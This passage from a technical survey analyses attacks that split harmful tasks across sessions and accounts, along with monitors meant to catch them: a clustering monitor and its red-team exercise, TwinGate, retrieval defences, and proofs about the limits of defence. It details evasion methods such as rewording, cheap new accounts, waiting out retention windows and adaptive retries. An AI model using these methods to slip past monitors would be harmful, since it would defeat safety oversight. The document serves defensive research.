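A general chat service probably has far more than 100 benign conversations for each one that is part of an attack. If the ratio were 10,000 to 1, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%, about 150 times lower than in the test, for half of the flags to be correct.

A standard monitor set to the same false-positive rate raises just as many false alarms and catches fewer campaigns, so the number of false alarms is not an argument against clustering in particular. But it does limit what a service can do with a flag. In the test, each false alarm meant that the monitor had refused an innocent user. A provider could instead use the flags to choose conversations for review, but then a person or another model would have to read hundreds of innocent conversations.

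### The red-team exercise

Six red teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months. They knew how it worked and could see the scores and clusters it assigned to their own requests. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

The exercise exposed two faults. A change of vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the judge's review, so the final version gathers evidence from related clusters. Ambiguous entries also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious entries.

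The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for one try variants across successive sessions, even when they switch user IDs. It became more likely to flag a request as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which red teamers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 (82%) in which they planted text meant to mislead the judge. These figures may overstate its performance, since the researchers used the same exercise to improve the design. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

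### TwinGate

The clustering monitor still tells its judge which session each entry came from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the service has no trustworthy account or session data and sees only one anonymous stream of requests. (They are a different group from Sun, Zhao and colleagues, who devised the matched controls.)

In such a stream, an ordinary embedding model is little help because it places A, B and C far apart if they concern different subjects. TwinGate uses an encoder trained to place requests according to the harmful goal they serve. To create training data, the researchers had three models that do not refuse requests split each of 8,681 harmful goals into fragments. They kept a split only if the combined answers earned the highest rating for harmful, usable content.

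All fragments of one goal get the same label, as does the full statement of the goal. Two fragments may have nothing in common with each other, but each has something in common with the goal, so training that moves both close to the goal also moves them close to each other. When the researchers left the full goals out of training, detection became substantially worse.

Let $z_i$ be the encoder's output for a harmful text $i$, and $P(i)$ the other texts in the training batch with the same goal. Write $s_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j / \tau$ for the similarity of two texts, where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how tightly the groups form. Training minimises

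$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_{ij}} \; - \; \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} s_{ip}.$$

The first term covers every other text in the batch, and the second is the average similarity to texts with the same goal. The loss falls when $i$ moves closer to texts with the same goal and rises when it moves closer to anything else. Benign requests appear only in the first term, so training pushes harmful texts away from them but never pulls benign texts together, which is why the researchers call the method asymmetric. A symmetric version did far worse.

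In use, TwinGate first checks with an ordinary encoder whether a request is nearly identical to an earlier one. If so, it repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise it uses the trained encoder to find the closest earlier request in the whole store, and blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold. If the encoder has learned to place A and B together, the request for A passes because it comes first, and TwinGate blocks the request for B.

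### How well TwinGate works

On harmful goals that were not in the training data, TwinGate caught more than 76% of attacks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. An attack counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one of its requests. In a related test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring three close neighbours before blocking, instead of one, cut the share of attacks caught from 77% to 51% and delayed the first block to request 4.11.

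The false-positive rate is per request, not per conversation. At 0.2%, someone who sends 50 requests a day has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, if errors are independent. A service that handles 1,000 benign requests a second would wrongly block up to two every second. A sequential monitor that read a fixed window of the same mixed stream blocked more than 10% of benign requests, but this is a poor test of that monitor because it was designed for one user's conversation.

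TwinGate receives the same evidence from two students who ask for A and B on the same afternoon as from one attacker who asks for both, so it could mistake the students for an attacker. The low average error rate could hide many such mistakes, because the benign requests in the test came from general collections of instructions and were not matched controls.

TwinGate's rule of repeating earlier decisions keeps them consistent for common requests, as the researchers intended, but it also makes the result depend on who asked first. If a student's request for C has passed, an attacker who asks for C in nearly the same words gets it too, and if TwinGate blocked the attacker first, it will also block the student.

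TwinGate did well against attackers who adapt. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time without a defence succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate, 16% when another model reworded its requests, and 18% when it could optimise them using the encoder's own parameters. More attempts did not help against TwinGate, but attackers given 25 attempts against TurnGate, the monitor from the previous section, achieved nearly 68% of their goals. TwinGate keeps failed attempts in its store, which makes the attacker's later requests easier to match. This is a strong argument for a memory that does not reset with each new chat.

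However, the attacks in these tests came from CKA-Agent, the same program that had split the goals in the training data. TwinGate did only slightly worse on fragments from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a splitting model that Sun, Li and colleagues had left out of training, but the training data still included fragments from a closely related model, Qwen3-32B. A human attacker who divides tasks differently could be harder to catch.

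They also derive an upper limit on the number of pieces an attacker can keep far enough apart to avoid detection:

$$n_{\max} \le \left( \frac{2R}{r} \right)^{d}.$$

Here $R$ is the angular radius of the region containing requests useful for the goal, $r$ is the smallest angle at which TwinGate treats two requests as unrelated, and $d$ is the region's dimension. If $R$ equals $r$ and $d$ is only 10, the bound is 1,024 pieces, while the tasks in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues need a median of seven. The bound therefore offers little reassurance unless training makes $R$ much smaller than $r$, and the experiments are better evidence.

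TwinGate compares each request with everything in its store, which the clustering monitor's designers thought would take too much computation. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory handled six million stored requests with almost no added delay, but at seven million the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds. At the tested rate of 1,000 requests a second, six million requests arrive in 100 minutes. Larger databases can cover a longer period, but an attacker can get around any fixed limit by waiting longer between requests.

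The researchers tested this by spreading each attack's requests as far apart in the stream as possible. When the store was full, TwinGate merged similar entries and discarded those that had gone longest without a match. Detection held up when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but became noticeably worse at 15%. Storing only a quarter would extend the memory on the same processor from 100 minutes to almost seven hours.

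### Do stronger models make the attack more dangerous?

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* used the blind comparisons described earlier to test how the risk changes with the strength of the victim model. It used 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of 12 domains. The attacker's model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that does not refuse requests, split each goal into five subquestions. The victim answered each subquestion in a separate session, in one to three sentences, and the attacker's model then combined the answers. A victim won a comparison if at least three of the four judges preferred the result built from its answers.

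Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger victims generally beat smaller ones. Four models also rated each result individually, from 0 to 1, for how convincing and specific it was. The table gives these ratings and the victims' refusal rates on the subquestions.

| Victim model | Refused outright | Refused but still gave useful information | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
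| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
| Gemma3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3 12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

Larger models in both families refused outright more often, but their combined answers were still more useful. GPT-5.2 has the highest rating even though it objected to about a fifth of the subquestions. In nearly all of those cases, it declined the harmful purpose but still supplied relevant information. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often and did comparatively badly in the head-to-head comparisons. Refusing a subquestion therefore seems to help only if the model withholds the information.

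The smallest model's rating of 0.845 is suspicious, because a few short answers from Qwen3 0.6B should not be enough to earn it. The model that combined the answers is more than 20 times larger. It was instructed to use only the answers it received, but it may have added its own knowledge, or the judges may have rated the result too highly. The study reports no result for that model working without a victim, which would be needed to measure uplift.

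The ranking is also less certain among strong models. When the four judges compared Qwen3 32B with GPT-5.2, they all agreed on only 20.5% of goals, and their agreement corrected for chance was close to zero (0.066). When they compared Gemma3 1B with GPT-5.2, they all agreed on 82.3% of goals. The evidence that a very small model is less useful to an attacker is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the strong models.

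The paper offers an explanation for the trend. Training brings a model's answers closer to a reference distribution, the answers that the training data imply. Let $R^*$ be the probability that $k$ answers from this reference distribution can be combined into something forbidden, $R_n$ the same probability for the actual model, and $\Delta_n$ the average amount by which the model's prediction loss on an answer exceeds the lowest possible loss. Then

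$$|R_n - R^*| \le \sqrt{k \Delta_n / 2}.$$

As a model improves, $\Delta_n$ shrinks and the model's risk must approach that of the reference distribution. The researchers point out that this does not mean risk always rises with scale. The bound is also loose. With five subquestions and an excess loss of 0.01 per word fragment, an answer of 100 fragments has $\Delta_n = 1$. The right-hand side is then about 1.58, which places no limit on the model's risk because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

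A small experiment supports the mechanism more directly. The researchers added the facts behind 100 sets of how-to instructions to a training corpus, left out the instructions themselves, and trained small language models of five widths on it. The wider models assigned higher probability to the omitted instructions, which suggests that larger models are better at combining scattered facts.

### Retrieving requests with the same goal

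The same study proposes a defence for this setting. When a request arrives, a retriever searches a store of past requests for those that seem to serve the same goal, and a language model then judges the new request alongside the retrieved ones. The retriever, IntentAlign-MiniLM, has only 22 million parameters. Like TwinGate, it is trained to give similar embeddings to requests that share a goal, but its training does this for benign goals too. That is safer here because no one is blocked for similarity alone.

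The researchers tested it on 2,005 reworded subquestions from 334 goals, half of them harmful. Among the ten closest matches, the retriever found 64.9% of the other subquestions with the same goal, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose model, which is more than 25 times larger. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the defence recognised 49.5% of harmful subquestions when it retrieved one earlier request and 76.5% when it retrieved five. It recognised 77.5% when the researchers supplied five requests that did come from the same goal, so most of the remaining misses with five retrieved requests were the judge's errors rather than the retriever's.

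The defence also flagged 9.0% of benign subquestions as harmful. With Qwen3 14B as the judge, this fell to 3.5%, but the share of harmful subquestions it flagged also fell, to 58.5%. More than half of the subquestions in the test were harmful. If instead one request in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates with Llama stayed the same, only about one flag in 1,200 would be correct.

In further tests, the researchers hid the original subquestions among 50,000 real queries from WildChat, and the closest match had the same goal 95.7% of the time. That figure dropped to 77.2% when they added five similar queries with other goals for each test query. With further competing goals in the store, the five retrievers they compared found a correct closest match for only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful queries. People who ask similar questions for other reasons are therefore a bigger obstacle to retrieval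 than the volume of traffic, and a real service has many such people.

This can also affect innocent users, because the judge may combine their requests with unrelated ones into what looks like a harmful task. The researchers acknowledge this risk and present the method as a tool for monitoring and triage rather than a complete defence. Adapted versions of the monitors in this section later failed under stricter conditions, as the next section describes.

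### The cost in privacy

These monitors have to store data from innocent conversations, because a request for one part of a harmful task may not look suspicious when it arrives. If a service stored only the requests that already looked suspicious, it would have no record of a well-disguised attack. Better detection therefore tends to require storing more data about people who have done nothing wrong.

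The three designs store different things. The clustering monitor keeps excerpts of suspicious conversations, and it may pass one user's excerpt to its judge because of what another user has just asked. It would probably most often store and recheck text from security staff, doctors and others whose ordinary work resembles misuse. The retrieval defence keeps the text of past requests and passes the closest ones to its judge.

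TwinGate stores lists of numbers instead of text and uses no account data. This is less private than it sounds, because the numbers must carry information about what each message meant for the monitor to use them. Ignoring accounts also means that a stranger's request can get an innocent person blocked, and the service has no record of who sent what to help it correct the mistake.

Sun, Li and colleagues say that storing such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles, and they present their smaller store as a partial solution. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before deployment. None of the three studies measures how much someone with access to the stored data could learn about a user.

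Providers already link some conversations. OpenAI has described combining safety signals across conversations, and *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* notes that Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Both companies also offer memory features that carry information from one chat to the next for the user's convenience. Extending this to safety monitoring would take little technical work, but someone who lets a chatbot remember their preferences has not thereby agreed to have their questions compared with those of strangers.

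Detection and privacy conflict most over how long to keep the data. If a service deletes its records after 30 days, an attacker can ask for one part of a harmful task, wait 31 days and ask for the next. If the service keeps records for a year, the attacker has to wait a year, but the service also holds a year of every other user's questions.

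## What has been proved about the limits of defence

A better monitor might pass a test that an existing one fails, so two groups have tried to prove what the best possible defence could achieve. Glukhov and colleagues calculated how much usefulness a model loses when the information in every answer is limited, regardless of who asks. Sun and colleagues, who introduced matched controls, studied an ideal monitor that reads all of a service's traffic and recognises every piece of a decomposed task, but does not know who pools the answers.

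### A cap on what each answer reveals

The leakage measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* compares an attacker's beliefs before and after an attack. A provider that wants a guarantee needs a figure in advance, so Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over all the answers the model might give. Let $\Phi$ be the set of beliefs that attackers might start with, and let $I(p; q_1, \dots, q_k)$ be the average leakage to an attacker with beliefs $p$ who asks $k$ questions. A defence satisfies their condition if

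$$\sup_{p \in \Phi,\; q_1, \dots, q_k} I(p; q_1, \dots, q_k) \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that even the best-placed attacker with the best questions learns no more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

A provider could not check every set of $k$ questions, so it would prefer to cap single answers and add up the caps. According to their theorem, if each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most

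$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} \delta_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ measures how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the conclusion is fixed.

The dependence terms can matter more than the caps. In the earlier example of a conclusion that depends only on whether two facts agree, neither fact leaks anything by itself, but together they leak $\log 2$. The whole leak is in $\delta_2$, so a cap on single answers would not prevent it. Glukhov and colleagues say that the dependence terms are zero if the model knows one true conclusion and all its answers follow from it.

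Even then, the bound as printed can fail if only some conclusions are forbidden. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and only "red" is forbidden. One answer reveals whether it is blue, and another whether it is green. If the secret is red, the two answers raise the probability the attacker assigns to red from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 1. Averaged over the three possibilities, each answer on its own leaks $\tfrac{1}{3}\log 1.5 \approx 0.135$. The theorem would therefore allow at most 0.27 for both, but together they leak $\tfrac{1}{3}\log 3 \approx 0.366$. The proof goes wrong at a step that sums over every conclusion instead of only the forbidden ones. A provider could repair the bound by capping everything an attacker learns, including about permitted conclusions, but would then have to withhold more harmless information.

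### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that meets the cap on single answers. They adapted it from a survey technique that protects respondents' privacy. The service returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise. An empty reply teaches the attacker nothing, so the average leakage is $t$ times that of the real answer. If $L$ is the most that any attacker could learn on average from any one answer, the service needs

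$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right).$$

Suppose $L$ is 1 and the provider wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. If the answers are independent and their leaks add up, each may leak 0.05, so $t$ is also 0.05. The service then withholds 95% of the answers that the defence covers, and it does so for every user because it does not know which ones are attackers.

An attacker can still get a particular answer by asking for it repeatedly. In ten tries, he gets it at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. His average leakage of 0.40 is within the budget, but whenever he gets the answer, he learns everything it contains. With 100 tries, he gets it more than 99% of the time. The provider therefore has to know how many questions one person can ask across all his accounts, as it would with a privacy budget for a database.

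Honest users lose as much as attackers. If an empty reply is worthless to them, the service is only $t$ times as useful as before on the questions the defence covers. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every defence that meets the cap on single answers. The most an honest user can learn from an answer is the sum of three quantities: $\varepsilon$, how uncertain she would still be if she knew what the attacker wants to know, and how much the attacker learns from the answer about permitted conclusions.

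For a doctor with exactly the same question as the attacker, the first quantity is zero. If every answer to that question is forbidden, the second quantity is also zero, and she can learn no more than $\varepsilon$. For a gardener whose question has little to do with the attacker's, the first quantity is large, so the limit hardly restricts him. Glukhov and colleagues call the loss of usefulness inevitable, but their proof shows this only for people whose questions overlap with an attacker's.

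The guarantee also requires information that no provider has: a complete list of forbidden questions and conclusions, and knowledge of what attackers might already believe. An attacker who knows B from a textbook may learn far more from C than one who doesn't, so $L$ will be too low if the set $\Phi$ omits the attacker who knows B. Computing $L$ also requires finding the worst case among all possible questions. The randomised defence is therefore useful mainly for showing what a guarantee would require.

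### Two worlds with the same traffic

Sun and colleagues instead consider an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power, the complete history of requests and all the links between accounts that the service can establish. It also has exact information about which piece each request would provide. The only information it lacks is which people can combine which answers (the access coalitions). Any monitor with less information can do no better, because the ideal monitor could make the same decisions.

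Suppose a service receives requests for A, B and C from three accounts that it cannot link. The accounts could all belong to one attacker, or to a student, a shopkeeper and an engineer who have never met. The requests have the same wording, timing and account details in both cases.

The monitor sees the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. If it decides partly at random, the proof uses the same random numbers in both. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is too, and so on for every later request. If the monitor allows all three, the attacker completes the task in the first world, and nobody does in the second. If it blocks C, it stops an attack in the first world but refuses an innocent engineer in the second, and it cannot determine from the traffic which of these it has done.

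Further analysis of the traffic does not help. The service could summarise the requests, compare embeddings, read the model's internal activity or inspect the answers before releasing them, but each method would start from the same requests and so give the same result in both worlds. The answer to C is equally useful to the attacker and the engineer.

The two worlds in the argument need not be equally likely. If most people who send a certain pattern of requests are attackers, a monitor can block that pattern and usually be right. The proof shows only that a monitor cannot tell with certainty from traffic alone whether a sender is an attacker, so calculating how often a defence must fail requires a stronger assumption.

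### The cost of blocking without knowing who pools

Sun and colleagues assume role exchangeability. For each piece of a task, they group the attacker's request with matched controls, which are benign requests for the same piece. They assume that each request in the group is equally likely to be the attacker's, whatever the monitor has observed. The monitor must then block each control with the same probability as it blocks the attacker's request.

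The attacker needs every piece, so the monitor has to block only one per task. Blocking the piece with the fewest controls refuses the fewest innocent requests. Suppose piece A has ten controls, B has twenty and C has five. Always blocking C stops the attack and refuses five innocent requests. If the provider will accept only one innocent refusal on average, it can block C 20% of the time, and the attacker succeeds in the other 80% of campaigns.

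For a collection of tasks, let $D$ be the sum of these smallest numbers of controls, and let $B$ be the number of controls that the provider is willing to block on average. If the attacker gets one attempt per piece, the lowest success rate that the best monitor can guarantee for every task is

$$\text{success} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

The monitor that achieves this makes one random decision for the whole campaign. With probability $B/D$, it blocks the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Separate decisions for each task would give the same success rate per task, but an attacker who needed only one success would almost always find a task the monitor had not blocked.

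Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with 365 pieces in total. With one control for each piece, $D$ is 91, so stopping every task means refusing 91 of 365 controls, or 24.93%. Their actual collection has 11,393 controls, spread unevenly over the pieces. For this collection, $D$ is 1,998, so the provider must refuse 17.54% of the controls to stop every task. If it may refuse only 1% of them, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%. A provider that leaves the tasks requiring the most refusals unprotected can stop a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.23% of the controls.

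These percentages refer only to people who ask for one of the pieces, and such people may be rare. In one test, a monitor was given the piece that each request sought and refused any request that would complete a task. It stopped all attacks but also refused about a quarter of the controls. Controls made up 5% of the benign requests, so the monitor refused about 1.3% of benign requests. If controls made up only 0.061%, as in another test, the same refusal rate would affect 0.0155% of benign requests, or about one in 6,500. Some providers might accept that, although some engineers with benign requests would still be refused. A real provider would also have to guard against many more than 91 tasks, so a larger share of its users would probably ask for a piece of one of them.

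### Why familiar accounts help

Role exchangeability fails if honest users keep using the same accounts and the attacker always opens new ones. Suppose a firm's engineers ask for C every week from one company account. A monitor can learn to allow C for that account and refuse it to new ones. The monitor might refuse the firm's first request, but that refusal becomes a smaller share of the firm's requests as its engineers keep returning.

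When all the controls for each piece were in one stable account, the ideal monitor could stop every attack by refusing about 0.80% of the controls, provided that the attacker made only one attempt. When every honest user also arrived through a new account, new accounts were no longer suspicious, and the monitor again had to refuse 17.54% of the controls to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues also tried random arrangements between these extremes. When the monitor could refuse at most 1% of the controls, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and most results fell between 36% and 91%.

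An account's history therefore helps in proportion to how much the habits of honest users and attackers differ. Relying on it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they look the same as attackers with new accounts. An attacker could also use an account with an innocent history, and the service may not be able to prevent this.

### Retries

So far, the attacker has had one attempt at each piece. If a monitor releases each attempt with probability $a$, independently, and the attacker can make $R$ attempts at each of three pieces, he gets all three with probability

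$$\left[1 - (1 - a)^R\right]^3.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the attacker's success rate rises from 12.5% with one attempt at each piece to about 91% with up to five. The only way to keep the rate from approaching 100% as attempts increase is to make some piece impossible to get. Under role exchangeability, honest users then cannot get that piece either.

Sun and colleagues recalculate the best monitor's limit with retries. Honest users who are wrongly refused will also ask again, so their refusals count several times. Let $\beta$ be the share of benign requests that the service refuses, and let $d$ be the smallest share of honest users it would have to turn away to stop every task. The lowest success rate becomes

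$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,\big[R - (R-1)\beta\big]}\right\}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1% and $d$ is about 5%, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time with one attempt per piece and 98.7% with sixteen. In the favourable case of familiar accounts, the success rate rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

However, this increase depends on counting refused requests. A person who asks for C sixteen times and never gets it counts as sixteen refusals, although she has lost only one answer. Sun and colleagues also derive the limit when the provider counts each such person once. If $f$ is the share of honest users who never get their answer, the attacker's lowest success rate is $1 - f/d$, however many attempts the attacker makes. The best monitor then keeps refusing the same piece, so retrying doesn't help the attacker. Their conclusion that retries defeat even an ideal monitor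 therefore doesn't hold if the provider caps refused people instead of refused requests, and a cap on people seems closer to what a provider would care about.

Defence is harder for real monitors, because their decisions depend on how a request is worded or which account sends it. An attacker can try different versions and note which ones pass. Sun and colleagues simulated this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options while learning which works best. An attacker who always used one version had a median success rate of 47.2%, and one who learned from the monitor's decisions reached 99.4%. The monitor could not learn in the same way, because blocking a request does not reveal whether the sender was an attacker.

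The simulation assumes that the monitor assesses each attempt without regard to earlier ones. A monitor that keeps a record of failed attempts could become harder to pass while the attacker is still learning. The proof for the ideal monitor does not need this assumption.

### The 91-task experiment

Sun and colleagues then tested working defences on the 91 tasks, each with two to six pieces. A policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of the matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

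They set each policy's thresholds on one group of task families and tested the policy on 20 others built the same way. They also used 11 families that were not used in training or calibration. The table gives the results for one attempt per piece. All ten policies stayed below the cap on unrelated requests.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed, similar families | Controls refused | Attacks that succeed, new families | Controls refused |
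|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
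| Record of pieces, matched by similarity | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Record of pieces, perfect recognition | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

On the new families, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against every policy that stayed within both caps. In a separate run with retries and many controls per piece, the success rate reached 100% within two attempts. The policies that stopped more attacks did so by refusing many more controls.

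The last row confirms the theory most directly. That policy always identifies which piece each request provides, but this does not solve the problem. With one record for all users, it stops every attack but refuses about a quarter of the controls. When Sun and colleagues gave it a separate record for each account, it refused no controls, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded.

Several of the 100% figures occurred because calibration chose thresholds that blocked nothing. This happened for TwinGate, the clustering monitor and the judge with neutral notes. To check whether better thresholds would have helped, Sun and colleagues chose them directly on the new families for the policies that had the necessary scores, which excluded TwinGate and the clustering monitor. The lowest attack success rate within the 1% cap on refused controls was still 96.3%. Raising the cap to 10% lowered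 it to 60.3%, and no policy in this comparison stopped every attack without refusing at least 65.4% of controls.

Across 1,381 threshold settings, the policies typically blocked attack requests only about 3% more often, in relative terms, than matched controls. This is good evidence that the policies were detecting the kinds of request that attacks are split into, rather than detecting attackers.

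### Where defences worked

Some defences did much better when few people had an innocent use for the pieces. With only one control for each attack request, attackers on the new families succeeded against the judge with a running summary 39.8% of the time with one attempt and 84.2% with five. Against the judge with neutral notes, they succeeded 65.0% of the time with one attempt and 100% with five. The figure of at least 99% therefore applies to services where many people have innocent uses for the pieces.

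Sun and colleagues also checked that their test could detect a successful defence. In this check, the word-pattern classifier cut the attack success rate on a single attempt to 8.75%, and the record of pieces matched by similarity cut it to zero, in some settings without refusing any controls. After one retry, both rates rose to almost 99%.

The first results are too good for the attack requests to have been indistinguishable from the controls, because blocking all the attacks would then have meant refusing some controls. Something must have marked the attacker's first requests, most likely the absence of the opening template mentioned earlier, which the controls had. The rewritten requests used for retries came from the same collection as the controls, so they had the template too. The sudden collapse after one retry may therefore show mainly that the attacker's second request included the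 template.

### The flaw in the controls

Sun and colleagues themselves found this shared opening, which gave several defences a false clue. The word-pattern classifier separated the original attack requests from controls almost perfectly, scoring 0.9999, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.4889 without the opening and the background text after it. The other scores also ended close to chance, between about 0.49 and 0.54, although most could still distinguish requests for pieces from unrelated traffic.

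The controls caused a second problem that deletion only partly addresses. The four policies that used a language model as a judge gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of 2,491 test controls, those characters contained only background text, so the judge did not receive the actual request. TwinGate read at most 64 tokens of each request, while the median length was over 1,300. After Sun and colleagues repaired its input, TwinGate could recognise pieces fairly well but still had no usable threshold within both caps.

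The success rates in the table come from requests with the shared opening, so they are weak evidence of how well the judges' designs would work if the judges could read whole requests. All four judges also used a model with only two billion parameters, probably far smaller than the one the original clustering monitor would use. These limitations do not affect the proof, which assumes that the monitor has perfect recognition.

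The experiment is also limited by its 91 tasks, which are all invented computer security programs that split into functions with clear tests. Other kinds of harm may not divide so neatly. The experiment includes only tasks for which language models produced at least ten working rewrites of every request. This shows that innocent-looking requests for the pieces can exist, but not that anyone sends them, and the harm done by refusing a piece depends on how many people do.

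Sun and colleagues also assume that no two tasks share a piece. If many tasks do share one, refusing it stops all of them. In their calculations, when 80% of the pieces were shared, the share of controls lost by stopping every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%, so this assumption makes only a moderate difference.

### Why other monitors reported better results

The clustering monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* caught about two thirds of campaigns while refusing 1.47% of benign conversations. This does not contradict the proof. The test included no matched controls, so the monitor could have succeeded by recognising work on a security exercise. Its designers say it helps when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence to cluster, but under role exchangeability, honest requests would leave any such evidence too.

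The two studies also define success differently. The clustering study counts a campaign as caught after a single refusal. In the 91-task experiment, an attacker can try again after a refusal, and the defence succeeds only if there is at least one piece he never obtains.

TwinGate also did much better in its designers' own test, where it caught more than 76% of attacks. Two of the designers, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote the 91-task study, so the later result is partly a stricter test of their own defence. In the earlier test, Sun, Li and colleagues included benign goals split by the same models as the harmful ones, so TwinGate could not rely on splitting style, but the benign requests were still not matched controls.

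They also proved a result that favours the defender. Each piece an attacker has already requested rules out some share $\gamma$ of the possible wordings for the next one, because TwinGate would find them too similar. If these exclusions are independent, the expected number of tries for piece $i$ is at least proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{\,i-1}}.$$

Whether this growth makes finely divided attacks intractable, as the designers say, depends on $\gamma$. If each earlier piece rules out half the wordings, the seventh piece takes about 64 tries, which an automated attacker can easily make. If each rules out 90%, it takes about a million. The theorem covers only the attacker's effort. An honest user who needs the seventh piece may have to search through the same excluded wordings, and she has no reason to expect that rewording her question will help.

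The retrieval defence in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* also depends on questions containing recognisable traces of the goals behind them. But if a student and an engineer independently ask for pieces of the same task, the defence can group their requests correctly by subject without revealing that the two have never shared an answer.

The two-worlds proof applies only to evidence that the service derives from its traffic. The service could tell the worlds apart if it had a verified identity tying the three accounts to one person, or a reliable record of what happened to the answers.

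## Controls on identity, access and use of answers

Sun and colleagues list several controls that their proof does not cover, including verified identity. Payment, rate limits, reputation and credentials can help show which accounts belong together or make it harder to hold many accounts. Restricted tools and sandboxes (environments cut off from real systems) limit what anyone can do with the separate answers. The paper's experiments tested monitors rather than these controls, so most of the direct evidence on the controls comes from the companies that use them.

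### Making new accounts expensive

An attacker who sends A, B and C from three accounts needs accounts to be cheap. Suppose each costs him an amount $c$, he uses each for one attempt, and the service lets an attempt through with probability $a$. To collect $k$ pieces, he pays on average

$$\frac{kc}{a}.$$

If each attempt requires a new $20 account and the service blocks half of all attempts, an attacker pays an average of $120 to get three pieces answered and $280 for seven. That would discourage someone who is merely curious, but not a criminal group that expects to steal far more. Every honest user pays the $20 too. Payment also lets the service link accounts that share a card, but this fails when the attacker spends other people's money, as the French-speaking activist did with his stolen API keys.

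Rate limits barely affect someone who needs only three answers. They do restrict how often an attacker can retry, and retrying helps greatly when only some requests are blocked. But an attacker who reaches the limit on one account can switch to another, so the limit works only if accounts are also hard to get. Strict limits would also obstruct programmers whose agents send hundreds of legitimate requests an hour.

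An identity check makes an attacker find another person, or another false identity, for each account. If the provider then joins the histories of all accounts verified by the same person, it can refuse to give him the last part of a harmful task even if he got the earlier parts through different accounts. But three friends can still each verify their real identity, request one part, and share the answers.

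Banning an account helps only if it happens before the attacker receives the last piece of the answer. An attacker banned after receiving two of three pieces still has both and needs only one more account to ask for the third. The number of banned accounts is weak evidence that bans work, because the owners may have opened new ones. A ban on a verified person is harder to get around than a ban on an account.

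### Approval for sensitive work

If C has few innocent uses, a provider can refuse it to the public and make exceptions for people it has vetted. This blocks the request for C itself, however many accounts the attacker has.

OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for advanced computer security work. In June 2026, Anthropic was restricting its Mythos-class models to selected partners because, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards against cyber misuse. In October it merged that arrangement into a three-tier scheme, whose rules it publishes in its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, when OpenAI described them in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

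| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised security tests and advanced vulnerability research | Organisations; a few individuals may have access by exception |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Defensive work, including checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
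| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and development of attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
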